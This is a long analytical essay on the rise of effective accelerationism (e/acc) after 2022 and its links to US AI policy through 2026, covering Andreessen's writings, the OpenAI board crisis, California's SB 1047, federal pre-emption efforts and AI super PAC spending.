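| Pause letter and later warnings | March to May 2023 | Faster growth from April; recruits who mention the warnings | Prominent adopters by summer; few recruits explain why |
| OpenAI board crisis | 17–22 November 2023 | A sudden burst of attention | Good fit |
| Forbes article | 1 December 2023 | More followers for Jezos and more press | Good fit |

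FTX failed because Sam Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of customers' money. When worried customers tried to withdraw their deposits in early November 2022, the exchange could not pay them all, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Effective altruism lost one of its largest donors and much of its reputation. The movement had been rich and widely admired that summer, but by Christmas it was easy to mock. The embarrassment returned a year later, when a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit ended.

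ChatGPT was released only nineteen days after the FTX bankruptcy, so we can't tell from the dates which contributed more to e/acc's growth. The jokes help a little. On 14 December 2022 Jezos captioned a picture of e/acc's "Christian faction" blessing the GPUs before training GPT-5. The post of 10 March 2023 is about a junior programmer who believes in AI doom because he has read LessWrong, and who will believe in utopia next week after reading some e/acc tweets. None of the posts from that winter in Know Your Meme is about Bankman-Fried. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that people were arguing about e/acc because AI had suddenly become interesting. FTX probably mattered more to people who already knew what effective altruism was.

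ChatGPT also makes it harder to tell whether the alarm affected e/acc's growth. It made AI visible to the public, which gave a much larger audience both to people who warned about AI and to people who wanted more of it, so the two movements would have grown together even if neither affected the other. GPT-4 adds to the problem because OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before the press reported the pause letter. Even if someone produced a chart of e/acc profiles that showed a change in growth that April, either the release or the letter could have caused it.

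The slump in venture capital has the opposite problem, because it came too early. Funding fell from its peak during 2022, when e/acc was hardly growing. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, also uses the slump to explain the other side, suggesting that technologists may have wanted regulation at an uneasy time for the industry because it reassured them that their work mattered. The same unease could have led other people to e/acc. Her list of supporters includes Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the customer-service company Intercom, and she notes that many of the technologists who took to e/acc did not work on AI. But because the slump could have pushed people either way, it does little to explain why some of them chose e/acc.

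That leaves the warnings themselves, and timing alone doesn't show whether they drove e/acc's growth. Prominent people took up the label roughly when one would expect if the warnings had provoked them, but the timing would also fit a fashion spreading steadily since ChatGPT. Testimony from recruits would be the best way to decide, and there is very little of it. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that he came across e/acc in about May or June 2023, at the height of the alarm. Yet he says he was attracted by its ethical system, which matched the way he already ran his life, and he does not mention the letters. One recruit's account proves little, and people often give grander reasons for joining something than the ones that moved them.

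Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, sees e/acc as a response to the "moral judgemental-ness" of effective altruists and as a comfort to highly paid researchers whose work will automate other people's jobs. If he is right, warnings helped e/acc by making engineers feel accused. But he is describing his opponents, since his organisation issued the extinction statement. Effective altruists had also been passing judgement on AI work well before 2023.

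### Andreessen's answer to the warnings

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sided with e/acc before the AI safety alarm. He called himself an accelerationist on 3 March 2023, and a day later he published "Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment", which addressed fears about jobs rather than safety. In November, Fortune (2023) wrote that he had been in the accelerationist camp "for years" before AI took over the business news.

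*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), dated 6 June, begins with the benefits of AI. Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely patient" tutor, and every scientist, artist and official a similar assistant. He expects faster economic growth, new medicines and fewer deaths in war, because commanders will make better decisions. He writes that developing AI is a moral obligation.

Andreessen then describes the widespread fear of AI as a moral panic, which he says most important technologies have set off. He concedes that a panic may contain a legitimate concern, but says it inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. To explain who gains from the panic, he borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported the bans because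 they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone can copy and change.

Andreessen's central claim is that the bootleggers win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted in order to break up "too big to fail" banks. He says the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. He expects the same from AI regulation, even if the Baptists are right about the danger.

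This is a good argument against the licences Sam Altman had supported in the Senate three weeks earlier, because established companies can usually afford a licence more easily than new ones. But it is a poor argument against the worldwide halt Yudkowsky proposed, which would leave the bootleggers with nothing to sell. Andreessen also had money at stake, since his firm invests in AI start-ups. He accepts that attacking people's motives is not enough, and then discusses five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality or help bad people do bad things.

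He makes two arguments about the first risk. One is that fear of killer AI is a category error. He says living things want to survive because evolution made them compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This does not answer Bostrom's argument, which requires only that a system choose effective steps towards a target, as a chess program does when it takes an undefended queen without wanting to win.

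Andreessen also argues that the people giving warnings have no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near. It is fair to ask for these things, and AI safety researchers have often struggled to provide them. But his own assurance that AI will stay under control is also a prediction, and he does not say what evidence would count against it.

He then returns to motives, suggesting that some AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important, that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles California's cults.

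Much of Andreessen's essay could not have appeared before the spring of 2023. He complains of people who propose anything from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on data centres, and he links to Yudkowsky's article in TIME, to press coverage of the pause letter and to a report from 1 May that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. He relies heavily on Yudkowsky's position. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objects that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen treats his extremism as the position of the whole group. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate in one passage and as mere code in another.

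Two other passages continue older arguments, and Andreessen could have written them even if nobody had signed a letter about extinction. Under the second risk, he moves from AI to social media, where he thinks efforts to remove hateful or false posts had turned into political censorship. He had watched this as a director of Facebook during the techlash. As Gordon (2023) reported the next day, he told people who want to restrict what AI may say that most of the world does not share their ideology. His reply on jobs repeats his essay from March.

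Andreessen was open about his reason for writing. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". His firm gave much the same account in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), which introduced the essay as an attempt to dispel fears about AI's risks, "both real and imagined". As an investor he may also have had private motives, but the dates, the links and his stated reason all fit the same explanation. He already disliked regulation, and he became much more vocal about AI after warnings about it had reached lawmakers.

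Andreessen seems to have been reacting to the prospect of rules at least as much as to the warnings. Yudkowsky had been predicting extinction for years, but Andreessen wrote his 7,000-word essay only after senators had started asking a chief executive about licences.

### The manifesto

In October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which was much broader. It opens with "We are being lied to" and lists the supposed lies, among them that technology takes jobs, reduces wages, increases inequality, threatens health, ruins the environment and corrupts children. People had made all these complaints long before ChatGPT, and several are older than computers.

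Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* has about 108 statements in fifteen parts, according to Wikipedia. The part on intelligence contains the strongest reply to the alarm about AI. Andreessen writes that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped it from existing. Most of the rest is about markets, growth, energy and the virtues of ambition. A day after the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) described it as more than anything "a political-economic tract".

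The list of enemies shows the same proportions. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under various names, of which he gives twelve. "Existential risk" comes first, and the list includes the "Precautionary Principle", but also sustainability, social responsibility, "de-growth" and "tech ethics". VentureBeat's headline picked out two others, "trust and safety" (social media companies' name for moderating what users post) and ESG (judging investments by environmental, social and governance standards). By Andreessen's account the campaign began in the 1960s, so it cannot be a product of the pause letter. His main grievance against the precautionary principle is that it held back nuclear power.

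At the end, Andreessen names 56 "patron saints" and recommends their work in place of footnotes. BasedBeffJezos and bayeslord come first only because the list is alphabetical and their Twitter names start with a symbol. The list also includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, so it places the two pseudonymous accounts in a tradition that Andreessen had been reading for much longer. He also took some of e/acc's language, including Land's "techno-capital machine", but not e/acc's indifference to the human body. He insists that the machine is good for people.

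Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, presented the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism about technology in general, which is a fair description. Without the alarm about AI safety, Andreessen could still have published most of it, with fewer lines about AI, but the June essay would have had no subject.

Some supporters of growth disliked the accelerationists' tone. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who supports the "abundance" movement, called this kind of politics "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He thought that treating so much of society with contempt would turn people against growth, which is the familiar worry about backlash, applied this time to the accelerationists.

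### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by the following Wednesday he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Some of those directors had ties to effective altruism. Many onlookers concluded that people afraid of AI had tried to stop it and failed. According to Truthdig, the press cast the affair as a conflict between effective altruists and accelerationists.

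Followers of e/acc readily saw it that way. Dodds quotes a young AI entrepreneur, Christian Lewis, who announced eight hours after the dismissal that "We really are at war now" and called it the work of a "doomer terrorist". Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" and Verdon wrote that nobody would ever trust doomers again. Molly White writes that the term e/acc entered the mainstream during those days.

The popular story may have been wrong. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part in the decision, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. This comes from a single anonymous source who was probably sympathetic to the board, but later reports of employees' complaints about Altman's honesty support this account. Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists, since he had signed the extinction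 statement in May and spent much of the year warning politicians about the dangers of AI.

Even so, the alarm affected how people understood the crisis. After eight months of public argument about extinction, people naturally suspected "doomers" when a safety-minded board sacked a famous chief executive for reasons it would not explain. In 2021 the same dismissal would have looked like a quarrel over management. The warnings therefore brought e/acc part of the attention it received that week, although the people who gave them had not asked anyone to dismiss Altman.

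### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

Nine days after Altman's return, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Its reporters had matched biographical details for Jezos and Verdon and compared recordings of their voices. Verdon confirmed it, told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian", and explained his fierce online character by saying that this is "what gets algorithmically amplified".

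Many people thought Forbes had behaved badly. Pirate Wires, a publication friendly to e/acc, accused Baker-White of naming Verdon against his wishes and hinting at a connection with white supremacy. Several writers who fear extinction from AI and think Verdon's ideas are dreadful also condemned the article. Verdon used the attention to publicise Extropic and began giving interviews under his own name.

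Much of the surviving press coverage dates from after this. Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (5 January 2024) told readers they would soon hear much more about an "obscure theory". A count of newspaper articles would therefore show e/acc taking off in the last weeks of 2023, long after the pause letter, but it would mostly measure the effects of a boardroom fight and an unmasking. Forbes had reason to be interested because famous investors had already taken up the label. Some of those investors may have done so because of the alarm, but the unmasking itself was unrelated to the alarm.

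### What people meant by the label

By the end of 2023, "e/acc" in a profile could mean several things, and two people who used it could support the same AI bill while disagreeing about whether human survival matters. Nick Davidov, who invests in AI companies, told Dodds that its real meaning is that "progress can only be cured by more progress", because growth pays to repair the damage it causes. He sees no value in the physics arguments, and he worries that AI will soon take clerical jobs in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia. Pandey believes that people who build AI are carrying out "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". If machines replaced biological humans, he would call it evolution rather than extinction.

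Others seem to have wanted to belong to a group. Santiago Cortés found at least seven offshoots of e/acc, each with its own label. She also found many profiles of ordinary users who, she guessed, hoped to be grouped with Andreessen and Tan. Bashir told her that the most enthusiastic followers tie their identity to being "builders" or founders. Mother Jones found the label among "rank-and-file techies" and on the profile of Martin Shkreli, the drug company executive notorious for raising the price of an old medicine.

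Adopting the e/acc label took little effort, and by more demanding measures the movement was small. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and went looking for allies, told Dodds that e/acc was "not a movement in the way I thought it was", as it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. It did have parties, including one Pandey organised for about 65 people, among them well-known founders and investors. In November hundreds danced under "ACCELERATE OR DIE" banners at a club night that Extropic co-sponsored. Grimes was the DJ, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to play in "enemy territory".

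A figure of 15 per cent circulates for the share of e/acc followers who hold the founders' most alarming view, that the end of humanity would be acceptable if machine intelligence carried on. The figure goes back to a critic of e/acc who wrote about the Forbes article in December 2023. He attributed it to "surveys" of people willing to put the label in their Twitter profiles, and hedged it as "perhaps roughly 15%". He gave no sample size, date or question wording. The surveys were probably Twitter polls, in which case the respondents were self-selected and some were joking.

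It is also doubtful that Verdon holds this position. The critic summarised him as favouring actions he thinks would probably kill everyone. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at almost zero, and one of his defenders replied that Verdon trusts markets to keep AI friendly, since a world with less consciousness would be worse by Verdon's own standards. Someone can be content for machines to succeed us one day without wanting them to kill us, and a poll may easily have conflated the two views.

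The critic cited the figure to defend the followers. He thought most of them held one of the more reasonable positions that shared the name, such as dislike of regulation or simple enthusiasm for technology, and he urged them to state it without the label. The little evidence about adopters supports him. Swarthy and Jezos had written about the future of consciousness, but many of the people who joined in 2023 wanted permission to build things and someone to blame for slow progress.

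## From an online label to US policy

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference that "effective acceleration" was too dangerous an attitude to bring to AI. She was referring to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which had started as a Twitter joke eighteen months earlier. Over the next three years the federal government did much of what e/acc's followers wanted. It dropped Biden's AI rules, told agencies to remove others, and tried to stop the states from writing their own.

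The founders of e/acc had little to do with the change in US policy. It came mostly from investors and politicians who had disliked regulation for years and who usually talked about start-ups, cost and free speech. Alarm about AI safety still matters, because some of the rules they fought had grown out of it. But a person can object to a rule without caring about the warnings behind it, so it helps to record whom each group blamed.

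| Step | Who acted | Main reasons given | Blamed people who warn of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Little Tech" agenda, July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz | Government favours big companies over start-ups | No |
| Campaign against SB 1047, 2024 | Investors, start-ups, OpenAI, Meta | Harm to open models and to start-ups | Some did |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Trump | Burdens on innovation, political bias | No |
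| Paris speech, February 2025 | Vance | Overregulation, censorship, protection for large companies | He dismissed worry about safety |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House | Red tape, political bias | No |
| Attempts to override state laws, 2025–26 | Trump, Republicans in Congress | Cost and confusion of differing laws | Not in the signed order |

### "Little Tech" and older interests

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls start-ups "Little Tech", in contrast to Big Tech. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to judge politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. It repeated the argument in Andreessen's 2023 essay about "bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation, but left out the "Baptists", who sincerely believe regulation is needed. It added that when big companies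 shape regulation in their own favor, productivity grows more slowly and politics becomes a fight over who gets what.

They made six complaints about the government:

- Regulators were using investigations and threats to hobble blockchain companies.
- Regulators were getting permission to do the same to AI.
- Agencies were pressing banks to drop start-ups they disliked.
- Agencies were stopping big companies from buying start-ups.
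- Defence and intelligence agencies favoured established suppliers.
- The administration had proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the firms that fund them.

Only one of the six complaints is about AI, and Andreessen and Horowitz don't mention extinction, effective altruists or e/acc. The complaint about acquisitions fits badly with the others, since someone who wants start-ups to replace Big Tech should hesitate to let Big Tech buy them. It makes more sense as the view of an investor, who gets paid when a start-up is sold.

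The firm held most of these views before anyone wrote a pause letter. It opened its first cryptocurrency fund in 2018, and in October 2021 it took proposals for light crypto regulation to Washington. By then the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's lobby, was campaigning against a bill to limit acquisitions by the largest platforms. Andreessen had been complaining about regulation in general since at least 2020.

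In December 2023, Horowitz announced that the firm would start backing political candidates, in a post that named AI as well as crypto. Biden had signed his AI order six weeks earlier, so alarm about AI safety may have influenced the decision. It had much less influence on where the money went at first. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, counted nearly $50 million in political gifts by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political committee. Fairshake spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, neither of whom was known for warnings about AI.

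Eleven days after the agenda appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on crypto, AI and start-up taxes in *Trump Vs. Biden*, and said they would support Trump. After Trump won, Andreessen gave AI a much bigger part in his account of the decision. He said in interviews that Biden's officials had told him in spring 2024 to expect a few large AI companies under close government control, and not to bother funding AI start-ups. This is one man's account of private meetings, and it is hard to reconcile with an agenda in which AI was one of six complaints. If it is accurate, he was reacting to a plan for controlling AI that was shaped partly by the previous year's warnings.

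### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 resulted directly from the alarm over AI safety. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

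Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, whose head Garry Tan had "e/acc" in his profile, were among the bill's loudest opponents. They made three main arguments. First, a company that publishes a model's weights can't control what strangers do with them, so the threat of a lawsuit would lead companies to stop publishing weights, which would hurt start-ups that build on free models. Second, training costs were rising, so start-ups would soon exceed the $100 million threshold themselves. Third, the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating the models, much as it punishes email fraud without licensing email.

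Wiener addressed part of this with amendments. Anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for the new version, and the shutdown duty would cover only copies the developer still controlled. The first argument still partly applied, because a developer would have had to take reasonable care over foreseeable misuse of published weights. The third argument, like Thierer's case against prior restraint, depends on people being able to recover from the first harmful use.

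Some opponents attacked the people behind the bill. Yann LeCun blamed "delusional think-tanks" for promoting an illusion of existential risk. OpenAI instead objected that regulating the most powerful models was the federal government's job. Several Democrats in Congress, who had no sympathy with e/acc, also opposed it. Elon Musk, soon to be Trump's largest donor, supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were put to risky uses, and he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He did not dismiss the danger, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Senator Scott Wiener that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lobbying may well have influenced the veto, but outsiders can't tell how much it mattered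 compared with the reasons Newsom gave.

Of all the steps into policy, the campaign against SB 1047 is the most likely to have been a backlash to the alarm, because the bill would almost certainly not have existed without the warnings of 2023. But most of the campaigners were fighting legal duties, and they fought similar duties in areas where nobody had warned of human extinction.

### A new administration

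After the 2024 election, some technology executives connected the result with e/acc. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, referred to effective accelerationism by name, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box welcomed the removal of "unnecessary red tape". Around then, Verdon spoke to Reason about the second Trump administration and why he thinks open-source AI needs no regulation. The interviewers asked whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", analogous to the American right to bear arms. Verdon said he wanted to keep AGI out of the control of any single company or government.

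Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but his order also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs. Trump had been promising to cancel it since December 2023, when he told an audience in Iowa that he would stop the use of AI to censor Americans. The 2024 Republican platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement order that gave much the same two reasons.

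Neither reason has much to do with extinction. The complaint about censorship came from earlier quarrels over what social media companies removed, and it would have applied to the parts of Biden's order about bias even without the safety tests. The order was also one of 78 Biden actions that Trump revoked together, most of which had nothing to do with technology.

Vice President JD Vance came much closer to answering the alarm. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, he said he had not come to talk about AI safety and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that governments should ask whether safety rules would benefit the public or the company when a large established company requests them. Andreessen had made the same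 argument in June 2023. He knew Vance and had invested in his venture capital fund years earlier, but the argument is common among libertarians and Vance could have found it elsewhere. Much of the speech was about European rules on privacy and online content, which predate ChatGPT.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures. The plan directed agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, consider a state's AI laws when handing out some federal money, and encourage the release of open models. It also called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidelines on AI risk. An e/acc follower could have supported all of this. But the plan also included proposals from the AI safety side, such as testing the most capable models for national security risks, researching how to control AI systems, and screening orders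 for synthetic DNA.

Rivalry with China was a separate cause of the same policies. The plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", and Andreessen and Horowitz also named a hostile China among their reasons in 2024. Officials who want to stay ahead of China have a reason to speed up AI even if they have never heard of e/acc.

Personal connections are the best evidence that accelerationist investors influenced the government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, became Trump's "AI and crypto czar", a title that combined the two industries Andreessen Horowitz most wanted to protect. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", so by his account the company was both raising the alarm and seeking to profit from the regulation that followed. The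 appointments brought the investors' ideas into government, including some that overlapped with e/acc's, but there is little sign of the physics of e/acc's founders or their hopes for life beyond biology.

### Overriding the states

States were writing AI rules while the federal government was removing its own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many dealt with subjects such as faked images, chatbots for children and discrimination in hiring. Congress can stop states from regulating a subject by passing a federal law that overrides theirs, which is called pre-emption.

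The first serious attempt was a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans put into Trump's budget bill in the spring of 2025. Adam Thierer, who wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, had proposed a similar "learning period" a year earlier, modeled partly on the 1998 moratorium on new internet taxes. The policy therefore clearly descends from the older case against prior restraint. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republicans were looking for another bill to attach it to (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

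Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. A draft leaked in November had attacked California's SB 53 as based on mere speculation about catastrophe. The signed order instead singled out Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Colorado's legislators were responding to concerns from AI ethics, and would probably have passed the law even if nobody had ever warned about human extinction.

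The administration fought both kinds of rule in 2026. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, the administration opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that was much more like SB 53 than Colorado's law was. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but the White House said it was "categorically opposed" and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the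 vote.

People who favour pre-emption mostly base their case on costs. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 panel where Schruers said that states define AI products differently and sometimes impose conflicting duties, such as checking users' ages without keeping the information needed to do so. He thought small companies would suffer most. His association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumption that pre-emption would speed up AI adoption.

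Fiefia replied that Congress had done nothing and that states can try out rules for others to copy. Jezos had praised the states' differing Covid policies for the same reason. Anyone who took that argument seriously would have trouble supporting a single national rule, unless they wanted that rule to prevent regulation altogether.

A compromise began to form in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports on developers of the largest models. AI safety campaigners had been seeking those same requirements from the states.

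Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Three years after Raimondo's speech, the accelerationist side had removed many federal rules but had not got Congress to override state laws.

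### Leading the Future

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as backers and described a plan to spend $100 million supporting politicians in both parties who were friendly to the industry and opposing those who held it back. The group said it would fight policies that "stifle innovation".

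The figures for its money differ a good deal, partly because some come from Federal Election Commission filings and others from the groups themselves.

| Item | Sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, main committee, raised in 2025 | $50.3 million | Federal filing |
| The same committee, contributions in January–March 2026 | $25 million | Federal filing |
| The whole network, raised by April 2026 | Over $140 million | Its own announcement |
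| Leading the Future, spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Press report |
| Public First, its rival, spent on the 2026 elections | Over $63 million | Its own figures |
| Fairshake, the crypto committee, spent on the 2026 elections | $166 million | Press report |

A handful of people gave nearly all the money in the filings. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and NOTUS together show that Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. All $25 million raised in early 2026 came from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) attributes half to each founder. The firm and its founders had therefore supplied about two-thirds of the main committee's money by the end of March.

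Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had announced $140 million. That is about $65 million more than these filings show. The difference may be pledges, or money for Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. By comparison, Little Tech PAC (2026), a committee run by Y Combinator, reported receipts of about $84,500 for the year to mid-July.

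Leading the Future's donors copied their methods from crypto, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) noted. The method is to raise enough money to frighten politicians, defeat one or two opponents, and give generously to everyone else. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

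Comparison with crypto helps show how much the alarm contributed. Nobody had warned that Bitcoin threatened human survival, yet the crypto industry, with many of the same donors, built a committee that outspent Leading the Future three to one in 2026. The prospect of rules was evidently enough to bring these investors into politics. So Leading the Future might have existed in some form even if the only proposed AI rules had concerned hiring and deepfakes, though it would probably have picked different targets.

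Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's safety law for large AI developers and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts spending on his primary at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two AI networks spent on all the primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bores lost the primary in June.

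Despite the victory, the network lost support. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of his analysis, adds that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

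On election day, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future had backed won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These totals overstate Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates held safe seats and had no record on AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports its defeat in a Senate race on which it had spent more than $4.1 million. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

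NDTV Profit points out that a group that only wants to prevent laws has an easier job, because a bill has to pass both houses and escape a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman similarly reminded campaigners that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The investors may therefore get much of what they paid for even after a poor election.

### What became of the label

By late 2026, e/acc came up more often in essays about Silicon Valley than in the politics it had supposedly inspired. NDTV Profit covers the election's AI money at length and calls Andreessen a billionaire venture capitalist, but doesn't mention the movement. Leading the Future presents itself as pro-innovation and has no use for a name that invites questions about whether machines should replace people. The slogans of e/acc's founders were good at attracting engineers, but the committee needs a message that wins votes in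 Florida and Utah.

Critics still use the label, often for Andreessen's views as much as the founders'. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write that accelerationism is influencing the development of AI. They describe e/acc as wanting to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", a phrase from Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". They offer no evidence about any particular policy, and as economists who want to move beyond growth, they have an obvious interest in having an opponent who wants unlimited growth. The former technology executive Mike Brock, writing on Techdirt, also treats e/acc and the manifesto as a single ideology, which he calls feudal and fascist. He sees it at work in reports that the Trump administration used tariffs to make other countries accept Musk's Starlink satellites, though governments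 were using trade threats to help their own companies long before e/acc existed.

The name has also appeared in the Romanian press. *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, an opinion piece on the newspaper Adevărul's site, presents accelerationism as a new religion with Beff Jezos as its thermodynamic priest, and sets it against Geoffrey Hinton and the founders of Anthropic.

Verdon still runs Extropic, which showed its first hardware in October 2025, and still gives interviews as Beff Jezos. He continued to defend e/acc in his 2026 interview on the Manifold podcast. None of the people behind the other three accounts in the first tweet has played a visible part in the lobbying or the election campaigns. Andreessen, whom the founders won over early, has played a large part, but he gave money to defend crypto before he gave any to defend AI.

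## Whether the timeline shows that alarm causes backlash

The dates show that the AI warnings of 2023 did not create the opposition to them, which already existed, though earlier warnings may have. Other evidence is needed to tell whether warnings enlarged that opposition, as some people think, or whether any profitable new technology attracts defenders, whoever warns about it, as others expect.

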